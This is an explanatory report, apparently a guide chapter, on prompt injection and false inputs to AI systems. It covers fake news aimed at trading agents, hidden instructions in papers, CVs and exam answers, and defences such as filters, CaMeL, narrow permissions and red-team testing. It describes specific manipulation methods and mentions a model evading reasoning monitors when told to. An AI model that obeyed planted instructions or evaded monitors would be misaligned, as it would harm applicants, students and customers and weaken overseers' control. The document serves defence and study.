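Source verification works only if the system checks something an attacker can't simply type. Lu and Zhang tried accepting only the 2,000 most common publishers in their collection. This stopped false articles from unknown websites without making ordinary forecasts worse, but when they put an accepted publisher's name on the same articles, the attack worked as well as before. A trading system could instead fetch the article from the publisher's own website or look for a matching filing with the US securities regulator. A check that only confirmed the source account wouldn't have caught the false tweet of 2013, which came from the Associated Press's real account. A filing is stronger evidence, but many true reports appear long before a filing, and some never lead to one.

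Cross-checking would have had a better chance of working in 2013, because other news organisations could have looked for signs of an explosion. The second source has to be independent of the first. Lu and Zhang had a model make a separate forecast from each article and then took the median. One false article had almost no effect, but with five the attack succeeded 52% of the time, because the false articles outnumbered the real ones. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading schemes in earlier work and found none that both verified the source and cross-checked the news.

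How much a firm loses by delaying a trade depends on how it trades. Wang and Saxena argue that the advantage from news disappears within seconds or minutes, which is a serious objection to delays for a firm that trades that fast. Rizvani and colleagues' system, however, places its orders at the next market opening, so it could often check the news overnight without delaying them. Kargarzadeh and colleagues got their best result, after deducting high trading costs, by holding shares for 40 trading days, and a firm that trades this way would lose little by waiting an hour.

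Of the four safeguards, only position limits still help when a fake passes every check. If the takeover report is false and the shares fall 5% after the agent buys, the agent loses $100 instead of $800. If many agents had the same limit, they would also put an eighth as much money behind the false report. The limit must be in ordinary code outside the model, and it should cover all unconfirmed news together, or an attacker could get around it with several posts. It also has to be fairly tight. Kargarzadeh and colleagues allow up to 40% of a portfolio in one stock, which may be reasonable for spreading investments but would let an agent invest a large part of the money because of a single false story.

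The firm can reduce the cost by raising the limit when confirmation arrives. In the takeover example, the agent could spend $2,000 at once and the other $14,000 after a second outlet confirms the report ten minutes later. It would then earn about $390 and give up $570, which is less than it would give up with either cross-checking or the position limit alone. If the report were false and no second outlet confirmed it, the agent would have only $2,000 at risk.

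## Screening tools and documents with hidden instructions

A job applicant can get deceptive text into a screening model more easily than someone can get a fake headline into a news feed, because the employer asks for the CV and passes it to the model. People who write complaints, insurance claims or exam answers have the same access, and they too gain from a better score. Some people hide an instruction in the document, while others invent experience, which a model may accept as readily as a trading agent accepts false news.

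### Hidden text in academic papers

The best-documented real attempts come from science. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some of them now give it to a chatbot. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on a public server for unreviewed research contained instructions for AI tools to praise them. White or tiny text hid the instructions from human readers. Most of the papers were about computer science.

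*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 papers by searching the server for phrases typical of such instructions. Nature also found 18, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The lists probably overlap heavily, so adding them up would count many papers twice. Nature counted 44 institutions and Nikkei counted 14, but Nikkei looked only at lead authors.

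The true number is probably higher. A keyword search finds only the wordings the searcher thinks of, and authors can hide text in the copy they send to a conference but leave it out of the public version. However, none of the counts shows that hidden text changed a review.

A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by instructing the AI to review a different paper. The instructions in all 18 papers favoured the author, and those in three papers outlined the review, with impressive strengths and trivial weaknesses. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, so some authors may have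 copied them without much thought.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected the professor's argument. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison, it called such hidden text scientific misconduct and compared it to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes an author who added hidden instructions without asking the co-authors and lost the paper, even though the conference's rules did not yet mention them.

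ICML explicitly banned prompt injection by authors for 2026 and announced that it would use software to detect it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned that one offending paper could lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors, even authors who did not know about the hidden text.

### When the organisers hide the text

ICML also used this technique. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. Staff also checked each suspicious review by hand.

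ICML used hidden instructions to catch 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. It then rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submission. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models had followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so hidden text still worked on the models of early 2026, at least when it asked for something harmless. Hidden demands for praise may be easier to counteract. They had no effect when Lin asked a model for critical comments, though he also cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

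Another conference, NeurIPS, copied the method later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer, saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document, and rejected the paper because he blamed its authors. He changed his mind when he found similar text in a second paper. An employer that automatically rejects CVs with hidden text could also wrongly blame applicants for text that someone else, such as a recruitment agency, had added.

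### Experiments with CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, gave two models a job description for an IT support specialist and ten invented CVs to rank. They added one sentence to one CV. The sentence either praised the candidate in general terms or told the model to prefer that candidate to all others. They ran each test 100 times, with the CVs in random order.

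When all ten candidates had five years' experience, adding either sentence moved the CV up by more than four places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2. The average position in a group of ten is 5.5, so the altered CV usually finished first or second. With GPT-4o-mini, the praise moved the CV up by only 0.6 places on average, and the command by 2.4.

In another test, half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates could "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, but this understates one of their results. With DeepSeek, the command raised weaker candidates by an average of 6.5 places. The five weaker candidates can't have averaged worse than eighth out of ten before the change, so the altered CVs must have finished at about 1.5 on average, above nearly all the stronger candidates. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gain was 2.6 places.

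The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated, and it almost disappeared when eight of the ten did. The researchers conclude that screening is most vulnerable when cheating is rare. Each cheat does gain most then, but honest candidates lose more when cheating is common, because every place one candidate gains is lost by another. Suppose all ten candidates are equally good and altered CVs always finish above the others. A single cheat gains 4.5 places on average, and each of the nine honest candidates loses half a place. With eight cheats, each gains only one place on average, but the two honest candidates lose four places each.

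Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, had nine models label 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then hid text in the profiles and counted how often the label improved. Hidden keywords, a trick borrowed from search engine optimization, had little effect on most models. Text that falsely claimed the employer had relaxed the job's requirements usually had the largest effect. With GPT-4o mini, it improved the label in 97.5% of attempts, compared with 12.6% for a direct instruction and 6.6% for keywords.

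A model's reasoning setting also made a large difference. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, but about 21% of the time at its high setting. An employer that chooses the lowest setting to save money may therefore get a screening tool that is much easier to manipulate. Some of the lowest success rates may be due to chance, since a model can give the same CV different labels on different runs.

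The researchers also asked three people with hiring experience to judge some of the pairings. They unanimously rejected 19 candidates. The models rated 5% of these candidates as potential or strong matches without an attack, and 42% with one.

### Experiments with exam answers

Students usually get one attempt at an exam and don't know the marking instructions. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) therefore tested texts that a student could prepare in advance and add to any answer. They used 30 questions from four subjects, 100 real student answers to each, and five models. On average, the added text raised the score in 56.9% of cases.

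The most successful text was a series of 32 answers, each with full marks and a made-up justification. It contained no command, but the models imitated the pattern. Grading systems are vulnerable to this because many use genuine examples to show the model how to mark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely followed plain commands, but the false examples worked on it much more often.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an added command raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The grading prompt had no protection against such commands.

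### What the defences cost honest people

Li and colleagues added a warning to the grader's instructions. The warning changed honest students' scores by less than 1%, but the false examples still worked in 40 to 84% of cases, depending on the model. A separate model that checked each answer before grading lowered that rate to between 15 and 23%. The calculation assumes the school could give every student it caught the score their original answer deserved, which would take extra work.

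Mu and colleagues measured how much two defences harmed honest applicants. The first was a rule that the model must reject anyone who tried to cheat. The second was extra training, with LoRA, to recognise instructions that did not belong in a document. The table gives the average attack success rate and the share of honest candidates the model accepted.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest candidates accepted |
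|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46% |
| Rule against cheating | 32% | 34% |
| Extra training | 27% | 36% |
| Both | 16% | 27% |

With both defences, the model accepted 42% fewer honest candidates than it did without them. The researchers report this as a "utility score" of 80.6%, which sounds much better because it also counts candidates the model would have rejected anyway. The figures appear to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B, so an employer using a different model would have to repeat the measurements.

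A company can also remove hidden text before the model reads the document. Lin describes a test that compares the text stored in a file with the text that software can read from an image of the page. Words that appear only in the file are hidden from people. This test is less likely to reject honest applicants than a rule that has the model guess who is cheating. But it doesn't catch visible text, such as a sentence of praise or a page of false examples in an exam answer that no teacher reads.

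### Small changes of wording

Small changes of wording can flip the label that a conventional sentiment-analysis model assigns to a text, even though the model can't follow hidden instructions. In an early experiment, reported in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot and colleagues used software to replace words in film reviews with near-synonyms until a sentiment model's label changed. They succeeded 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues' reworded financial texts show that the weakness has persisted.

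Suppose a bank sends customer letters that score −0.60 or lower to a senior handler, and one letter scores −0.55. A program can delete one word at a time to find out which words affect the score most, then try synonyms for those. For a 100-word letter, this takes 100 queries to test the words and 25 to try five synonyms for each of the five most important ones. The program might replace "disappointed" with "disgusted" and lower the score to −0.65.

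The bank can make this harder by keeping exact scores secret and limiting how many letters one person can submit. The customer could still practise on a similar model, but changes that work on that model might not work on the bank's. Someone who hides an instruction for a language model needs less practice, because the same sentence can work in many documents. But hidden text, unlike a reworded letter, is evidence of an attempt to cheat that software or staff can find.

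### One manipulated score on a shortlist

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, a model scores their CVs, and the ten with the highest scores get an interview. Anna would be tenth with 81 points and Carl 120th with 62, but Carl hides an instruction in his CV and the model gives him 95, the highest score. The nine applicants above Anna each drop one place and still get interviews, but Anna drops to eleventh and doesn't get one.

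The average score rises by (95 − 62) / 200, or about 0.17 points, so a manager who monitors only the average won't notice. Anna won't notice either, so she has no particular reason to complain, whatever legal duties the employer has.

An employer that used both of Mu and colleagues' defences to stop Carl could do more harm than he did. If the defences downgraded applicants in the top ten at the same rate as in the experiment, about four honest people would lose their interviews to other applicants. The real number would probably be lower, because strong candidates are less likely to be near the boundary between acceptance and rejection. But if few applicants cheat, even one or two honest people wrongly removed from each shortlist would be too many.

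### What a human reviewer can correct

The employer can have someone read the ten CVs before inviting anyone. That person normally sees Carl's score of 95 next to the formatted page, where the white text is invisible. She is more likely to notice the problem if the software shows her exactly what the model received and highlights anything hidden.

Even without this help, she would probably reject Carl if he were plainly unqualified, but she would have more trouble if he had moved up from 15th place instead of 120th. When Mu and colleagues asked three raters whether candidates matched a job, all of them agreed in only 25 of 61 cases. A reviewer can therefore find a manipulated score reasonable, or overrule a correct one because her taste differs.

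Neither the CV experiments nor the exam experiments measured how often reviewers overrule a score. ICML's experience is discouraging, because its reviewers were experts who had promised to judge the papers without a language model, and its method could catch only careless violators. An employer can measure how often its own reviewers change scores, but a rate of 1% could mean that the model is very accurate or that reviewers are approving its scores without reading the CVs. The employer can check by slipping in 20 test CVs with deliberately wrong scores. If the reviewers correct only two, they have missed 90% of them. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score should make them less likely to defer to it.

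A reviewer who reads only the top ten CVs can undo the harm to Anna by removing Carl, because Anna is eleventh and takes his place. But the reviewer can't help applicants whom the model scored too low, such as an honest applicant wrongly marked down for cheating, because their CVs are among the 190 she never reads.

Suppose eight of the 190 applicants left off the shortlist deserved an interview. By reading the next 20 CVs on the list, the employer would find any who narrowly missed the shortlist, but not someone in 150th place. A random sample of 20 has about a 60% chance of including at least one of the eight. The employer would find few good applicants this way at any one vacancy, but over many vacancies it could estimate how often its model rejects them. A bank can sample its low-priority complaints in the same way, but should read the sample the same day in case it includes a polite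 letter from a fraud victim.

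## Defences and how to test them

A company can defend against an attacker's text at several points. Some defences make the text less likely to deceive the model, while others limit what the model can do if it is deceived.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. An attacker buys a £20 lamp, then emails a complaint containing a hidden instruction to refund £400 to a card he names. The shop can defend itself at six points, from its choice of model to the records it keeps.

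### Training the model to rank instructions

Suppliers train models to give the operator's instructions more authority than text in an email, but this works only if each message has the correct role. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to teach them to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of planted instructions that failed in its internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that about 2 attempts in 1,000 succeeded, down from 38.

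The supplier does this training, so the shop mainly pays for it in the price of the model. The shop can also mark which text came from outside. Microsoft has a technique for this called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and David C notes that even simple tags around outside text can help. Neither training nor tagging forces the model to ignore an instruction.

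Training is less reliable when an attack looks unfamiliar or reaches the model by another route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but had become more likely to follow malicious instructions in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies that situation as one where staff paste in the text themselves. This is probably because pasted text arrives in the user's own message and so carries the user's authority. An employee who pastes the lamp email into a chat may therefore have less protection than one whose assistant fetches it with a tool.

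### Filters on input and output

A filter is usually a separate model that looks for signs of an attack. It can check the email before the assistant reads it, or check the refund before the shop's software issues it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes both kinds. "Probes" inspect whatever a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

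Filters miss attacks that don't look like attacks, such as the EchoLeak email. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises companies to distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

A filter's false alarms affect honest customers. Suppose a shop has a million chats a year, of which 500 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest chats. Each year, the filter would catch 475 attacks and wrongly flag 9,995 honest chats.

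attacks caught = 0.95 × 500 = 475

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,500 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are right = 475 / (475 + 9,995) ≈ 4.5%

If staff spend one minute on each alert, they need about 175 hours and find an attack in fewer than one alert in twenty. If the filter blocks chats automatically, it turns away nearly 10,000 honest customers. In both cases, 25 attacks get through.

The shop can make more of the filter's alerts correct by using it only where attacks are more common. Suppose the assistant is about to issue a refund in 20,000 of the chats, and 400 of these are attacks. If the filter checks only these chats, it catches 380 attacks and raises 196 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alerts are correct. The other 100 attackers want something else, such as customer records, and the shop needs another defence against them.

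### Keeping untrusted text away from a model that can act

David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer can't issue refunds, so a model that has read a customer's email shouldn't be able to issue them either. This would stop the attacker, but the shop would also lose the automatic refunds it wanted.

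Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, preserves more of the assistant's usefulness by dividing the work between two models and ordinary software. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to deal with the lamp complaint and refund the customer.

The "privileged" model reads the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the order number, amount and card, and calls the refund tool.

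The "quarantined" model reads the email but has no tools. It can only fill in the values that the program needs. If it follows the hidden instruction, it will return £400 and the attacker's card number, but it can't add a step to the program, such as one that exports the customer list.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a record to every value showing where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies a rule, called a policy, that programmers have written for that tool. The shop's policy could reject any card number that came from an email and any amount above the price in the order record. The interpreter would then refuse the refund even though the attacker had completely deceived the quarantined model.

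Willison proposed the division into two models in 2023. Nikolaou and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers found this was not enough on its own, because an attacker could still change the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. The developers added the records and policies to prevent this. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has also developed a system, FIDES, that controls the flow of information with fixed rules.

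*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing assistants, while its performance on legitimate tasks remained "comparable". That is too vague for a purchasing decision, because the loss depends on the work. A request to do whatever a customer's email asks is hard to turn into a program before anyone has read the email. A strict policy also rejects an honest customer who wants her refund on a new card because her old one has expired. The shop could measure the loss by running 200 past requests through both an ordinary assistant and a protected one. If the ordinary assistant completes 180 and the protected one 160, the loss is one in nine completed requests.

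CaMeL has other drawbacks. Someone has to write and maintain the policies. The design also treats the user's own request as trusted, so it would not have protected the Instagram accounts, where the attackers were the users. And it can't check whether a permitted value is true, so a customer could still lie about a broken lamp.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL applies each policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool, so a long program may do most of its work and then fail at the last step because it lacks an approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. If it finds a path that lacks a required approval, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The check approximates loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

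### Narrow tool permissions

A tool should be able to do only what the job requires, a principle called least privilege. A Federal Register notice (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, lists this principle among the controls that organisations already use for AI agents.

The shop could build a refund tool that takes only an order number. Ordinary code would look up the price and send at most that amount to the card that paid for the order. Even if the attacker had full control of the model and nobody recognised the attack, he could get back only the £20 he had paid.

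Narrow permissions make an assistant less flexible. Suppose a shop issues 300 refunds a day and its assistant can send money only to the original card. If one customer in 50 needs the refund sent to a different card, staff have to handle six refunds a day themselves. Programmers also have to set limits for every tool, and may set them too loosely if they want the assistant to handle unusual cases.

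An attacker can still misuse whatever the limits allow. If he orders 100 lamps from 100 accounts, keeps them and gets every refund, he takes £2,000. A daily cap on total refunds would limit this loss, but he could use up the cap on purpose and delay honest customers' refunds. The shop could instead have staff handle refund requests above the cap.

### Confirmation by a person

An assistant can ask for approval before it acts, but it matters whether the model or ordinary code determines when it asks. OpenAI measured the effect of a confirmation policy, which is instructions that tell the model when to get the user's approval. OpenAI tested agents in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. These conditions could lead agents to make mistakes, so the results measure more than prompt injection.

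With the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of tests, and unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes was lower to begin with and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its data-leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy doesn't help when a model fails to recognise an action as risky, because the model then won't request approval.

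The shop's own software could require an employee to approve every refund above £50, whatever the model decides. The approval screen should take the amount and card from the refund request, not from the model's summary, which an attacker may have influenced. If the employee needs 30 seconds for each of 300 daily refunds, approving them all takes two and a half hours. If only 40 are above £50, she needs 20 minutes and is less likely to start approving them without looking.

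### Logging with alarms

David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries. In the shop, an attacker might send five emails that each lead to a refused refund. An alarm after the third refusal could switch off automatic refunds for the attacker's account until an employee has read the emails.

Monitoring requires detailed records of what the model read, what it wrote and which tools it called, as well as someone who can act on an alarm. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that alerts staff who can stop the work.

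An alarm comes too late if the attack works the first time, which is more likely if the attacker has practised on a copy of the assistant. A model can also sometimes evade monitors that read its written reasoning, as OpenAI found when testers told Astra to do so. The shop's alarms should therefore rely mainly on what the tools did.

### Which attacks each defence helps with

Besides hidden instructions, the shop may face customers who lie about a parcel or ask for a neighbour's order. The table compares what the defences do about each problem.

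| Defence | Hidden instruction in an email | False claim that a parcel never arrived | Request for a neighbour's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes success less likely | Little help | Little help |
| Filters | Catch some attempts | Little help | Little help |
| Separation, as in CaMeL | Attacker can change values but not add steps | Little help | Little help if the attacker is the user |
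| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the loss | Refuse it, if the tool checks who owns the order |
| Confirmation by staff | Stops it if staff notice | Stops it if staff check the delivery record | Stops it if staff check identity |
| Logging with alarms | Reveals repeated attempts | Reveals customers who claim often | Reveals repeated refusals |

Defending against false claims requires checking their source, as it does in trading. The shop can get the delivery record from the courier instead of asking the model whether the customer sounds honest.

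### Testing with new attacks

Many companies test a defence with a list of known attacks, which NIST's *Technical Blog* shows can be misleading. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents based on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models in AgentDojo at the time. While working on an ordinary task, such as one involving email or banking, an agent came across planted text with instructions to do something harmful.

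The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

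The 81% figure can't be used to judge the models of late 2026, but the comparison still matters for how companies test. Attackers who can adapt to a model or defence generally succeed much more often than a fixed list of known attacks does. A fixed list is useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. To estimate how well a defence resists a determined attacker, a company needs testers who know how the defence works and have time to try to beat it.

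NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company that tests its own model with attacks collected from weak models may therefore learn little if they all fail.

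A single average can also hide the most serious results. NIST tested five attacks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but running the malicious program was both very damaging and more likely than most to succeed. The shop should report a separate rate for each kind of harm, because a 2% success rate for exporting customer records would be worse than a 20% rate for unwanted advertising.

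### Repeated attempts and clean results

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 1% per attempt, as in the example of a stricter model at Meta, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still succeed occasionally in use. By the same formula, if the true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that result can't rule out a rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a test with no successes is 3 divided by the number of attempts. To support a claim that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, the shop needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

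Attempts are independent if they all have the same chance of success and the result of one doesn't affect the others. Real attempts often don't meet these conditions. When NIST repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all five attacks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some must therefore have failed all 25 times.

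An attacker may also learn from each failure and improve the next attempt, in which case the formula underestimates the chance of success. It overestimates the value of repeating an attack that doesn't suit the target. The shop should therefore test many different situations and let testers improve their attacks in each one.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5, with and without its filters, on 24 July 2026. In the coding test, an automated attacker trained on earlier models made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, where the model operates programs through their windows and buttons, the attacker was trained on the test cases themselves and made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. In the browser test, professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the results for Opus 5 and its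 predecessor, with both models allowed to reason before acting.

| Test and filters | Opus 4.8: successful attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken | Opus 5: successful attempts | Opus 5: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, none | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, none | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
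| Browser, none | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The computer-use result shows why the number of broken scenarios matters. Without filters, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.54% chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have broken. Instead, 13 withstood every attempt and one failed 7.5% of the time, which gives an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The shop needs to know whether its refund tool is more like the 13 scenarios or the one, and it can't learn that from the average.

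Anthropic argues that these conditions favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the system in advance and risk detection with each attempt. This is true of many attackers, but not of those who have practised on a copy of the system.

Both developers also report results on attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, which hosted the contest with 13 models. Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The Opus 5 test used 1,130 attacks and no additional filters, while the Astra test used 1,810 attacks and had safeguards switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, appears in both system cards, with an attack success rate of 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. A buyer who wants to rank Opus 5 and Astra would have to test both on the same attacks, preferably with the tools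 its own assistant will use.

Cheaper models can be much less resistant to attack. In Anthropic's version of the test, the attack success rate was 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, two less capable variants of Sol. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched more expensive models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant to the Gray Swan attacks, though, than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A company that uses a cheap model to answer customers shouldn't rely on test results for the supplier's best model.

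### Can developers remove the flaw?

David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. He believes a company can at best make attacks less likely or less harmful. It therefore has to manage the residual risk, which is what remains after its defences are in place. If it can't accept that risk, he writes, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

Developers can cite a rapid fall in successful attacks. In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate without filters fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and then to 3.70% for Opus 5 two months later, according to VentureBeat. The computer-use results also improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.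 Based on the July results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be solved in browsers, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

The improvement is large, but the evidence doesn't show that the problem is solved. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but by the rule of thumb, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios (3 divided by 129) could still be vulnerable. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts would give a lower figure, but the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. The result also depended on auto mode, which is part of Anthropic's own products, so a shop that builds an assistant on the same model would have to provide equivalent filters itself. Not every new model has improved on the last, either. Without filters, attacks in the browser test succeeded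 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5.

David C's argument is about whether an attack can ever succeed, while the system cards report how often attacks do, so both can be right and the shop can use both in its planning. Suppose the shop faces 1,000 attempts a year to get a false £400 refund. At Opus 4.8's rate in the coding test without filters, about 70 would succeed and cost £28,000. At Opus 5's rate, about six would succeed and cost £2,400, or about £120 if the refund tool also limits each refund to the £20 the attacker paid.

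This calculation works for refunds because each success costs little and the shop can absorb the average loss, but it doesn't work for a tool that can export every customer's records, since one success would expose them all. Even at 0.18%, the rate for Opus 5 with probes, an attacker with 400 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The shop should not give that tool to any model that reads customers' emails.

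## A risk assessment before deployment, worked through for a bank

Before launch, a company has to decide which tools are too dangerous to give a model. A risk assessment records that decision and the reasons for it. The example here is an invented bank in the European Union, and all its figures, including test results and losses, are also invented.

The bank has two million customers and is considering three proposals. Its web team wants a public assistant that answers questions about fees, loans and lost cards without requiring a login. The bank's app already has an assistant that handles 6 million chats a year, and the call centre wants it to be able to change customers' addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. The complaints department wants a sentiment-analysis model to decide which complaints staff read first. Eva, the board member responsible for operational risk, will approve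 or refuse each proposal.

She has two voluntary guides and two laws to work with. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) suggests actions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, sets minimum security requirements. The current version, EN 304 223, dates from December 2025 and replaces the April specification that David C used for his advice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data the bank uses, and the EU AI Act sets duties that depend largely on a system's purpose.

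### Purpose and simpler alternatives

ETSI requires a company deciding whether to create an AI system to document the business need for it, the security risks, and ways to reduce them. NIST also suggests recording the intended use and the assumptions behind it. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before a company uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must explain why the use is necessary and proportionate, which is difficult if nobody has considered a simpler option.

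The simpler alternative to the public assistant is the website's search box, which finds the right page for six visitors in ten. In a trial, the assistant helped eight in ten and passed the others to staff.

The case for the app assistant's new power is weaker. Customers change their contact details 150,000 times a year, and nine in ten use a form in the app. The others phone the call centre, which costs the bank €6 a call. If the assistant took over all 15,000 calls, the bank would save €90,000 a year.

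The bank receives 60,000 complaints a year, and 6,000 of them are urgent, for example because a customer has lost her savings or can't pay rent from a blocked account. Staff read complaints in order of arrival, so some customers wait ten days. Instead of using a model, an employee could skim each complaint for 30 seconds on the day it arrives. With 240 complaints per working day, this would take two hours a day. Eva asks the department to test this option too.

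The purpose also determines which duties apply under the AI Act. The Act classes judging a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not detecting fraud. The main duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

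None of the bank's three proposals appears to be on the high-risk list, so the postponement does not affect them. The Act regulates emotion recognition more strictly than sentiment analysis, but defines it to include only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or face. This definition would cover a model that judged callers' tone of voice, but not one that reads letters. The complaints model could, however, become part of a high-risk use if the bank fed its scores into loan decisions.

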